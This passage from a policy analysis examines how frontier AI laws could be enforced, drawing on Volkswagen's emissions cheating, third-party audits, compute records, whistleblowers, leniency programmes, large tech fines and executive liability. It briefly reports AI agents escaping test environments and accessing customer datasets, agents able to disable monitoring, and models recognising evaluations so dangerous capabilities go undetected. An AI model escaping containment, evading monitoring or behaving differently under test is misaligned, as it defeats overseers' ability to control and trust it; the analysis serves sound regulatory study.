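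European law is only slightly easier to apply to the escapes. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its definition covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets, which might not meet that definition. However, the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, also counts serious cybersecurity breaches and asks providers for a first report within five days of learning of one. According to the dates in the table, OpenAI met that deadline for the Hugging Face incident. Whether Anthropic met it depends on when the company found out.

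Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the rules don't apply during a test but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that companies always have to report an incident. If a court disagreed with Virkkunen, the EU could lose its claim to reports about models still in testing, which the public knows least about.

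### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

From late 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could recognise an emissions test. In a laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a standard pattern of speeds, and its steering wheel hardly moves. The software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected these conditions and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

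The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, was not looking for fraud when it found the problem. It expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones because American limits were stricter, and it wanted evidence to show European regulators. In 2013 it paid West Virginia University about $50,000 to test three cars. The university's engineers drove them with portable measuring equipment in the boot. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly complied.

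The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled almost 500,000 cars for an update that didn't solve the problem. California's air regulator kept testing. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new diesels for sale. Outsiders had spent $50,000 to detect the problem, but regulators needed another 16 months and the power to block sales to find its cause.

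About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Fines, buybacks, compensation and legal fees cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States. It paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It had already agreed to a US settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and reduce pollution. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018.

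American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with American regulators, received seven years. In Germany, Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, pleaded guilty in 2023 and received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. A Munich court also gave suspended sentences to two of his former colleagues. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four more former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced the former head of diesel development to four and a half years in prison and another defendant to two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal, denies wrongdoing. His trial began in 2024, but the court suspended it because of his health.

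AI models can also recognise tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now do this more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Models can do this without an engineer having programmed it, which makes it harder than in Volkswagen's case to decide whether anyone is to blame.

The remedy that worked for cars was to test them in ordinary use. Outside researchers can similarly test a commercially available model by sending it realistic requests that don't look like an evaluation. But the developer sees those requests and can close the researchers' accounts, whereas Volkswagen couldn't stop anyone from driving its cars. Nobody outside the company can run these tests on a model that is only used internally.

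### Audits and the question of who pays

Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Unlike the public, an auditor can compare the tests a developer promised with the dated results, ask the engineers about any that are missing, and check whether the company protects its model weights as its framework describes. But auditors normally work from samples, and a developer could behave differently for most of a year between visits. A weak framework also limits what an audit or an officer's certificate can prove.

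The developer pays the auditor, which saves public money but gives the auditor a reason to please its client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of this danger from a different industry, based on an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

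The researchers assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much each mattered. Illinois could still adopt all the changes without spending public money, by collecting the fees from developers and choosing the auditors itself. A harder problem is that auditors have standard instruments for measuring smoke but none for measuring how dangerous a model is.

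### Records of computing use

A large training run is difficult to hide from whoever supplies the computers. A typical AI chip of 2024 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. With 100,000 of them, a developer would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A company that rents enough chips to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in about three days leaves a trail of invoices, and even one that owns its chips needs a great deal of electricity. Records of computing use can therefore reveal a frontier developer that has never identified itself as one. These records cost little because cloud companies already keep them to bill their customers.

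European law requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large computing clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Billing records show how much computing a customer used but little about what it was for. A developer with its own data centres could describe a training run as ordinary service to customers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on, so an inspector could check whether the developer had trained the model as it claimed. This would provide much stronger evidence, but it would require special features in the chips and an inspector with the right to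 examine the chips.

A regulator can use the developer's own computing logs to catch a skipped test. An evaluation of a large model runs on specific machines, at a specific time, on a specific version of the weights. If the framework promises a test of the final version, and the logs show no activity between the end of training and the release, the regulator has reason to ask whether the test took place. The regulator would have to request the logs before the developer deleted them, so a rule requiring developers to keep them for several years would be useful.

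### The people inside

Employees can reveal what the other methods miss. They know whether a test was run, what the first result was before somebody asked for another, and who objected. Their tips also help with the main weakness of requests for information, which is that the regulator has to know what to request. The state pays for little more than a web form and staff to read the tips.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that the company's own management did not, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility as a result.

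A later study by the same economists, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), estimated how many corporate frauds go undetected. It used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced the firm's clients to find new auditors and exposed them to unusually close scrutiny. By comparing these companies with others, the economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. Those companies had audited accounts, shareholders and an experienced regulator, so regulators probably don't yet do better at detecting skipped safety tests. Even if they caught one in three, the fine needed to deter the skipped test in the worked example would be $1.5 billion, two and a half times the maximum EU fine for that developer.

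The AI laws give employees some help in reporting violations. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only safety staff, so an engineer on another team who sees a suspicious log has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Mätzler notes that the EU's AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a tool for complaints. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office invited anyone who knew about the incident under investigation, or similar ones, to contact it.

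An employee who tips off a regulator may have seen only part of the story, misunderstood it or have a grudge, so the regulator still needs documents to prove a violation. Staff at AI companies also tend to know one another, and colleagues may guess who talked. A researcher with shares worth several million dollars has a lot to lose. In 2024 OpenAI had to drop exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company.

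### When penalties discourage reports

Developers supply much of the information that regulators use against them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report about agents that could disable monitoring, and its research, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta was entitled to use these documents, but lawyers at other laboratories may now advise their companies to write less down, and heavier penalties would make that advice more tempting.

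If heavier penalties discourage developers from reporting violations, regulators might need to investigate much more to make up for the lost reports. Suppose agents escape 100 times a year across the industry. With mild penalties, developers report 60 of the escapes and regulators discover a tenth of the other 40, so regulators learn of 64 in total. If heavier penalties cut voluntary reports to 20, regulators would have to discover 44 of the remaining 80 to learn of as many, which means raising their detection rate from 10% to 55%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the effect for AI developers.

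Aviation deals with this problem by treating accidental violations differently from deliberate ones. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. The aviation regulator normally waives its penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or aircraft accidents. An AI version could exempt a developer from fines for an escape that it reported promptly, but still fine it for escapes that it hid or allowed to happen again.

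Competition law offers leniency even to deliberate offenders. In the EU and the United States, the first company to confess to a cartel can escape its entire fine. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated that the American policy introduced in 1993 raised the rate of cartel detection by 62% and cut the rate of cartel formation by 59%. The second figure comes from a model of companies' behaviour, because researchers cannot observe cartels that never formed.

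Leniency works on cartels partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that skips a test has no partner who might confess, so the fear of exposure has to come from others, such as an employee, an outside evaluator or an auditor who might report the company. A leniency rule will therefore probably work better if regulators also protect and reward people who come forward. The offer of leniency should expire once the regulator begins asking questions. Otherwise, a company could stay silent until the first subpoena arrived and then confess.

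Neither Article 101 nor SB 53 provides for such leniency, but the Commission could announce a leniency policy without new legislation. California has less scope for such a policy because, under its flat cap of $1 million per violation, hiding an incident can't carry a heavier maximum penalty than causing it.

Rewards could make employees more willing to report violations. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the sanctions exceed $1 million, and has paid out more than $2 billion since its programme began in 2011. The money comes from the wrongdoers' penalties, not from the victims or the SEC's ordinary budget. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found some evidence that rewards matter. In healthcare, where many frauds cheat the government and whistleblowers can claim a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.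 Healthcare differs from those industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

The size of a reward of this kind depends on the size of the penalty. At 10% to 30%, an employee who exposed a violation that led to a $600 million fine in Europe would receive $60 million to $180 million. In California, a $1 million penalty would yield $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than a researcher earns in a year. Under the SEC's rule, it would yield nothing, because the sanction has to exceed $1 million. American states could instead set a fixed minimum reward and fund it with a levy on large developers, much as New York already charges them for its AI office.

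Large rewards can also tempt an employee to wait while a violation grows, or to gather confidential files that could help someone steal a model. A state could discourage waiting by reducing the reward for anyone who delayed reporting a known danger. It could also give staff a secure way to describe what they have seen without copying files, and have investigators collect the files instead.

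## Have large fines changed what companies do?

Regulators have fined large technology companies billions of dollars under privacy and competition law. These cases are the best evidence on how frontier developers might respond to fines, because there have been almost no fines under the new AI laws. In most of the cases, the company changed at least part of what the regulator objected to, but usually because the fine came with an order to do so. In some cases, the company made the change years before it paid the fine.

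### No known fine under the frontier AI laws

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission was still asking questions and had not announced a fine under the AI Act's rules for models.

On 2 December, the day the AI Act's ban on non-consensual AI-made intimate images took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps. It did so under an older law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, 2026).

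No company is known to have been penalized under SB 53 either. Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on older state law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that State Senator Scott Wiener thinks it was a mistake to replace his vetoed bill, SB 1047, with a narrower law. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. South Korea's AI law has applied since January 2026, but the government promised at least a year without fines.

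AI companies have taken more notice of privacy regulators, who can already fine them. In July 2026 Italy's Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, under the GDPR. Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children* notes that the company left its privacy notice in English for more than a year after launching the service in Italian. It published a translation in August 2025, nine months after the investigation began and almost a year before the fine. The investigation may have prompted the translation, but the company could have had other reasons.

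### Ceilings and actual fines

The table compares seven fines, or pairs of fines, with the legal maximum, using each company's worldwide turnover in the financial year before the fine. The social network X does not publish its turnover, so its percentage is based on outside estimates of $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

| Company, law and year of the fine | Ceiling, as a share of turnover | Fine | Fine as a share of turnover | Time from first violation to fine |
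|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android), competition law, 2018 | 10% | €4.34 billion | 4.6% | 7.5 years |
| Meta, GDPR, 2023 | 4% | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | Almost 3 years |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | 10% | €500 million | 0.15% | 13 months |
| Meta, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | 10% | €200 million | 0.14% | 13 months |
| Google, Digital Markets Act, 2026 (two fines) | 10% for each | €460 million and €430 million | 0.13% and 0.12% | 28 months |
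| X, Digital Services Act, 2025 | 6% | €120 million | About 5% | 27 months |
| Facebook, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order, 2019 | None | $5 billion | 9% | Up to 7 years |

The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has one of the highest maximum fines in the table, but its actual fines were the smallest relative to turnover. Each was about 1.2% to 1.5% of the maximum. The Apple and Meta violations had lasted only about a year, and the Commission may also have wanted to avoid a confrontation with Washington.

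For a frontier developer with a turnover of $20 billion, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at $600 million. If the Commission imposed the same share of the maximum as it did in the Android case, the fine would be about $275 million. If it followed its practice under the Digital Markets Act, the fine would be $7 million to $9 million, or less than four hours of sales. A high ceiling is therefore a poor guide to the fine a company should expect, especially under a new law.

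### Google's Android case

The Android case is the most complete example of a large fine because the court proceedings are over and Google has paid. The Commission found that from 2011 Google used its control of Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, to protect its search engine. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser, and promise not to sell phones with unapproved versions of Android.

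The Commission opened its investigation in April 2015 and fined Google in July 2018, according to a timeline from Digital Policy Alert (2026). In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the part of the case about revenue-sharing agreements and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the final ruling on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*, 2026), more than 15 years after the conduct began.

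Google's parent company, Alphabet (2026), reports that it paid $5.2 billion that month, including interest. The fine itself was $4.7 billion (Dent, 2026), so the interest was about $500 million over almost eight years, or roughly 1.4% a year. If Google could have earned 15% a year on its money, paying $5.2 billion after eight years cost it about as much as paying $1.7 billion immediately. Alphabet also grew while the courts considered the case, so the amount it owed fell from 4.6% of its turnover to about 1.3% of its 2025 turnover, even with interest.

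Google changed its contracts before the courts had ruled on its fine. The 2018 decision gave it 90 days to end the conduct or face daily penalties of up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover, or about $15 million a day. At that rate, a year of refusal could have cost more than the original fine. Google said in Gulf News' *EU's top court confirms record antitrust fine of 4.1 billion euros* that it had adapted its agreements in 2018. It let phone makers pay to license its app store without Search and Chrome, and later gave users a screen for choosing a search engine.

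The changes made little difference to competition in Europe. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, by the economists Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, estimated that the new choices reduced Google's share of mobile searches there by less than one percentage point. By the time the Commission acted, most Europeans had used Google for years and few wanted to switch. The effect was much larger in Russia, where Google had a strong local rival, Yandex.

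The fines of 2017 to 2019 also did not keep Google from being fined again. In 2017, the European Commission fined it €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. In July 2026, the Commission fined it €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Digital Markets Act covers more services than the earlier law, and Google had changed how it displayed shopping results, so it was not just repeating the old violation. Still, a multibillion-euro fine had not stopped it from favouring its other services.

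A fine can also lead to private claims for damages. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* shows that the company paid $3.0 billion in 2024 for the 2017 shopping fine. In July 2026 a Swedish court awarded the price-comparison site PriceRunner about $2.1 billion in damages, plus interest, for the way Google had displayed shopping results. Alphabet has appealed. If courts uphold awards like this one, private claims could cost Google more than the fine did.

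### Meta, Apple and X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because Meta's European headquarters are in Dublin. In May 2023 the commission fined Meta for sending European Facebook users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The commission had not wanted to impose a fine, but other European regulators overruled it and told it to set the starting point for calculating the fine between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum.

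The regulator also gave Meta five months to suspend the transfers, which could have cost it much more than the fine of about $1.3 billion. Meta had told investors that about 10% of its advertising revenue, or some $11 billion a year, came from Facebook users in EU countries. But before the deadline, the EU approved a new arrangement with the United States that gave companies a lawful way to transfer data, so Meta never had to stop. It appealed against the fine, and Irish law does not let the regulator collect a fine until a court has confirmed it.

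The Digital Markets Act produced changes faster. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple for preventing app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its app store. It fined Meta for making users choose between paying a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties. Apple changed its terms as the deadline expired, but added new charges for developers who promoted outside offers. Meta negotiated for longer. In December 2025 the Commission announced that, from January 2026, Meta would let European users choose to share less personal data.

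Apple and Meta also appealed. EU rules let a company that appeals provide a bank guarantee instead of paying the fine. Alphabet did this after it was fined €3.0 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, so the fine did not immediately reduce its cash.

The European Commission fined X in December 2025 for three violations of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and transparency online. X sold verification badges without properly checking who was buying them, kept an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to data. The Commission gave it 60 working days to propose a solution for the badges and 90 for the other problems. X appealed in February 2026. Of the European fines, this one was probably the closest to its legal ceiling, which suggests that a company's willingness to comply depends on more than the percentage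 it has to pay.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

A 2012 Federal Trade Commission order required Facebook to be honest about users' privacy settings. The commission later accused the company of breaking that order, for instance by letting apps collect data about users' friends. Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty at the time, and paid in 2020 after a court approved the agreement.

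Facebook's shares rose by almost 2% on the day news of the settlement emerged, which added about $10 billion to its value. The company had already warned investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, so the rise partly reflected relief that the terms weren't worse. Rohit Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, argued that Facebook might have gained more from its violations than it would pay.

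The settlement also required a privacy committee on the board, regular outside assessments, and a privacy review of every new or changed product. In January 2025 Meta said it had spent more than $8 billion on privacy since 2019. That total includes work it would have done anyway, but the new requirements may still have cost Meta more than the penalty.

In May 2023 the agency accused Meta of breaking the new order as well. It alleged that the outside assessor had found serious gaps in the privacy programme, and that Meta had misled parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. Some of this conduct dated from before the $5 billion settlement, so the accusations do not prove that the penalty failed. The agency proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme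 complied with the order. It did not ask for a larger fine. Meta went to court to block the changes.

### Studies of corporate fines

Economists have looked for patterns across many companies because individual cases can't show what a company would have done without a fine. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed more than 200 American pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the effect came from mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was serious about enforcement. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

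The fines were small by the standards of the technology industry. They probably worked because mills must regularly measure and report their discharges, so the regulator learned about many violations without searching for them. The study's main weakness is that it relied on those same reports, and a mill could have responded to a fine by reporting less accurately. AI developers have no equivalent routine measurement of danger to report.

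Evidence from privacy law is less encouraging. *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reviewed 26 studies of how companies responded to the GDPR and California's privacy law, and found little sign of meaningful compliance. Most of the studies covered the laws' early years, before the largest fines, so they are better evidence about weak enforcement than about heavy fines.

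Researchers disagree about whether fines stop companies from rejoining cartels. *Recidivism Revealed* (Connor, 2010) counted several hundred companies that had joined more than one international cartel over two decades. *Recidivism Eliminated* (Werden, Hammond and Barnett, 2011) counted only companies that offended again after an American conviction, and found none since 1999. The narrower definition is a better test of deterrence, because many of Connor's companies belonged to several cartels at once, before anyone had punished them. However, current and former Justice Department officials wrote the second study, which assessed their own department's record and could count only the cartels that regulators had caught. The United States also imprisons people who run cartels, so the result can't be credited to corporate fines alone.

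Share prices can help separate the effect of a fine from the other effects of a case. In *The Effect of EU Antitrust Investigations and Fines on a Firm's Valuation* (2013), Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta studied listed companies that the European Commission had investigated over about three decades. They compared each company's share price with the price expected from general market movements. The companies lost about 3% of their value after a surprise inspection and about 3.6% after a decision against them. The fine explained less than a tenth of the loss. The economists thought the loss was mainly due to investors expecting the companies to stop profiting from their illegal conduct, although legal costs and damage to the companies' reputations could produce the same pattern.

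Reputation seems to matter most when a company has cheated the people it does business with. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 American companies accused of misreporting their finances, and estimated that the damage to their reputations cost them more than seven times as much as all their legal penalties. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) studied almost 500 environmental cases and found no such extra loss, as the companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost.

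Both studies measure what investors expected, which may differ from what the companies eventually lost. But they suggest that a frontier developer would suffer more from lying to its customers or investors than from endangering strangers. If so, official penalties would have to provide most of the deterrence against catastrophic risks.

### Whether the money or the order did the work

Google has several times changed its conduct in response to an order without having paid a fine. In a case about search advertising on other companies' websites, it made the changes the Commission wanted before the final decision in 2019, which fined it €1.5 billion. A court annulled the fine five years later, and the Commission's appeal is pending. In the United States, the games company Epic sued Google over its app store without seeking damages. A judge ordered Google to change how the store works, and Alphabet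 reports that it introduced the changes in October 2025.

An order works particularly well if complying is cheap and the regulator can easily check the result. At the end of 2021, France's privacy regulator fined Google €150 million because refusing cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, took more clicks than accepting them. The fine was less than 0.1% of Alphabet's turnover, but the regulator also ordered Google to fix the problem within three months or pay a further €100,000 a day. In April 2022, Google announced a button that let Europeans refuse all cookies with one click. The order didn't stop Google from steering people towards advertising cookies when they created an account, which was partly why the regulator fined it again in 2025.

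Financial penalties still matter, because a company may ignore an order if breaking it costs nothing. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows. Microsoft delayed, and the Commission fined it €280.5 million, at €1.5 million a day. In 2008 the Commission fined it another €899 million for charging too much for the information, an amount a court later reduced to €860 million. Microsoft took three and a half years to comply fully, even as the penalties accumulated.

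Companies appear to respond more to penalties they can still avoid than to fines they already owe. After the July 2026 decisions, Google had 60 days to comply with the Digital Markets Act or face further penalties. Verdict (2026) gives the maximum as 5% of global turnover, but the law applies that percentage to average *daily* turnover. Alphabet's maximum would be about $55 million a day, which would exceed the €890 million in fines within three weeks.

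The Commission has no clear power under the AI Act to impose daily penalties on model providers. In California, Bonta's case against OpenAI seeks a court order as well as penalties. The order would require the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If granted, it could change OpenAI's conduct more than the penalties would.

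### Fast-growing developers in a race

These cases mostly involved practices that continued for years, such as contracts with phone makers, so even a late order could stop them. A frontier developer, however, might skip a safety test in the weeks before a release. A regulator that finds out after the launch can order the developer to run the test, but it can't undo the early release. Fines matter more for violations like this because the developer has to be deterred before it skips the test.

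Orders should carry over better to continuing duties. A regulator could require a developer to improve its security, keep computing logs or isolate its test systems, and check repeatedly that it is doing so. Daily penalties would suit these duties for the same reason they suited Google's contracts.

Growth weakens a fine more for AI developers than it did for Google. Alphabet's turnover rose about 3.6-fold in the eight years between the Android decision and the payment of the fine. If a developer's turnover grew tenfold during a two-year appeal, a fine set at 3% of turnover would equal 0.3% by the time the company paid it. Unless the fine carried a high rate of interest, the company would have a strong reason to appeal.

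A race between developers can also make the violation more profitable. Suppose that a developer's annual rate of sales rises steadily from $40 billion to $90 billion over a year, and that skipping some tests lets it reach each level of sales a month earlier. It would gain about $4.2 billion in extra sales during the year. At a 30% profit margin, it would earn an extra $1.25 billion, slightly more than the EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion for a turnover of $40 billion. The fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be imposed, and the early launch might also win customers who stayed for years.

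The small number of frontier developers helps a regulator, because news of a fine would reach every major laboratory within hours. In the paper industry, a fine influenced mills across a whole state. A prompt fine for a violation that all the laboratories understood could therefore affect the AI industry more than the size of the fine suggests. But the laboratories would also notice if the regulator settled for a tiny fraction of the maximum, or if the developer kept the profits from its early launch while the appeal continued.

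## Has personal liability changed what executives do?

The United States and Britain made executives personally liable for certain failures long enough ago that some results are visible. Prosecutors and regulators rarely use the laws written for this purpose, and most executives who went to prison for corporate fraud had broken older laws. However, there are signs that naming a responsible person improved how people worked inside companies. The evidence that clear responsibilities improve behavior is stronger than the evidence that fear of punishment does.

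### Many fraud convictions, few for false certificates

By July 2007, five years after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal task force had won 1,236 convictions for corporate fraud, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents. The Department of Justice's list included the former head of the lender Mercury Finance, who received a 10-year prison sentence. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom received 25 years. Prosecutors mostly relied on older fraud laws, partly because many of the crimes took place before the Act. Four years after the Act passed, Madigan's *SOX* counted only a handful of court cases over violations of the Act itself.

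The best-known test of the certification offence ended in an acquittal. HealthSouth, a hospital company, had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and all five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Prosecutors charged its founder, Richard Scrushy, with fraud and with wilfully certifying false accounts. His lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him. In June 2005, an Alabama jury acquitted him of every charge. *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, in The New York Sun, called the verdict a "crushing defeat" for prosecutors.

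The certification offence requires knowledge, so Scrushy could still claim that he did not know about the fraud. The new law punished two of his finance chiefs, who had pleaded guilty to certification offences, but not him. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower, found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

The SEC's civil cases over false certificates are easier to prove. The overwhelming majority of those brought in more than two decades named executives of smaller listed companies, according to *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). In one case, described in Posner's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications*, the SEC alleged that a chief executive had signed a filing and its certificate without reading either.

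The SEC was also slow to use its power to recover bonuses from executives who had done nothing wrong themselves. It first did so in 2009, against Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, who eventually repaid $2.8 million.

### Whether certified accounts became more reliable

Companies could have become more honest even though few executives faced charges. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examines American companies' accruals from 1987 to 2005 for signs of manipulation. Accruals are the estimates and timing adjustments that turn a company's cash flows into reported profit. A company can inflate its profit by assuming, for example, that more customers will pay their bills. This kind of manipulation increased until 2002 and then fell.

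But companies increasingly manipulated their profits through business decisions instead, such as cutting research spending. In a survey of 401 finance executives by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), about 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. A chief executive can truthfully certify accounts that reflect these cuts. Similarly, an AI developer whose executives must certify test results might report them more honestly but run fewer tests that could produce bad results.

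It is hard to credit certification with the better accounts, because Congress also required audits of internal controls and created a new regulator for auditors, and executives had just watched prosecutors pursue the heads of Enron and WorldCom. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed a decade of research in *SOX after Ten Years* and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved but the evidence on causes was weak.

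Researchers came closer to isolating the effect of a signature by studying an SEC order from June 2002, a month before the Act passed. It required the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts, most of them by mid-August. If investors thought a signature made accounts more trustworthy, the companies' shares should have reacted. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no meaningful effect on share prices, trading volume or volatility. Hirtle (2006) looked only at the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that their shares rose when their chief executives certified. Investors may have valued the signature more at banks because outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans. If so, that is a mildly encouraging sign that signatures could also be informative at AI companies, which outsiders know even less about.

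### The British regime in practice

The most detailed official review of the UK's Senior Managers Regime is the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry.

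The PRA warned against reading too much into a survey of firms by their own regulator. Reid noted in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample also covered less than 10% of the 1,500 firms concerned. The Banking Standards Board, a separate body, asked bank staff whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because junior staff have less reason to overstate the regime's benefits, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime.

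Firms also described changes such as better handovers between senior staff, clearer responsibilities for the board and better ethics training. When PRA supervisors find a serious risk, they increasingly ask the firm to name the senior manager who will deal with it. About 70% of supervisors said the regime helped them hold individuals to account. Bank staff interviewed for a study by the trade association UK Finance gave a similar account, according to Freshfields. In *Stocktaking the Senior Managers Regime*, the association called the work of introducing the regime "massive, but justifiable".

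Few of these managers have faced punishment. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it completed mainly concerned older rules. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline a senior manager for breaking its conduct rules. They made 16 such reports in about four and a half years across roughly 7,850 senior manager posts, or about one a year for every 2,200 posts. The PRA considered this number modest.

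The regulators have since imposed a few penalties under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. He had not made sure that the bank's main supplier was ready before TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers then could not use their accounts. TSB itself paid £48.65 million, about 600 times as much.

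Abarca's case is a useful precedent for penalizing an executive over a missed safety test, but the fine was far too small to deter someone who expected a $20 million bonus from an early launch.

The British government now wants a lighter version of the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response*, published in April 2026, sets out plans to halve the administrative burden. Regulators would approve fewer senior managers in advance, and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities would move from legislation into regulators' rulebooks. Legislation would also no longer require firms to certify each year that certain staff below senior managers are fit for their jobs. These changes need an Act of Parliament. The Treasury still intends to hold senior managers accountable, so the reforms are not evidence that individual accountability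 failed.

### Food and drug executives

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, food and drug executives can be guilty of a violation they didn't know about. Prosecutors used the doctrine extensively in the 1960s and 1970s, according to FDA Law Blog's *Will We See More Strict Liability Prosecutions?* (2009). Cases were then rare until 2007.

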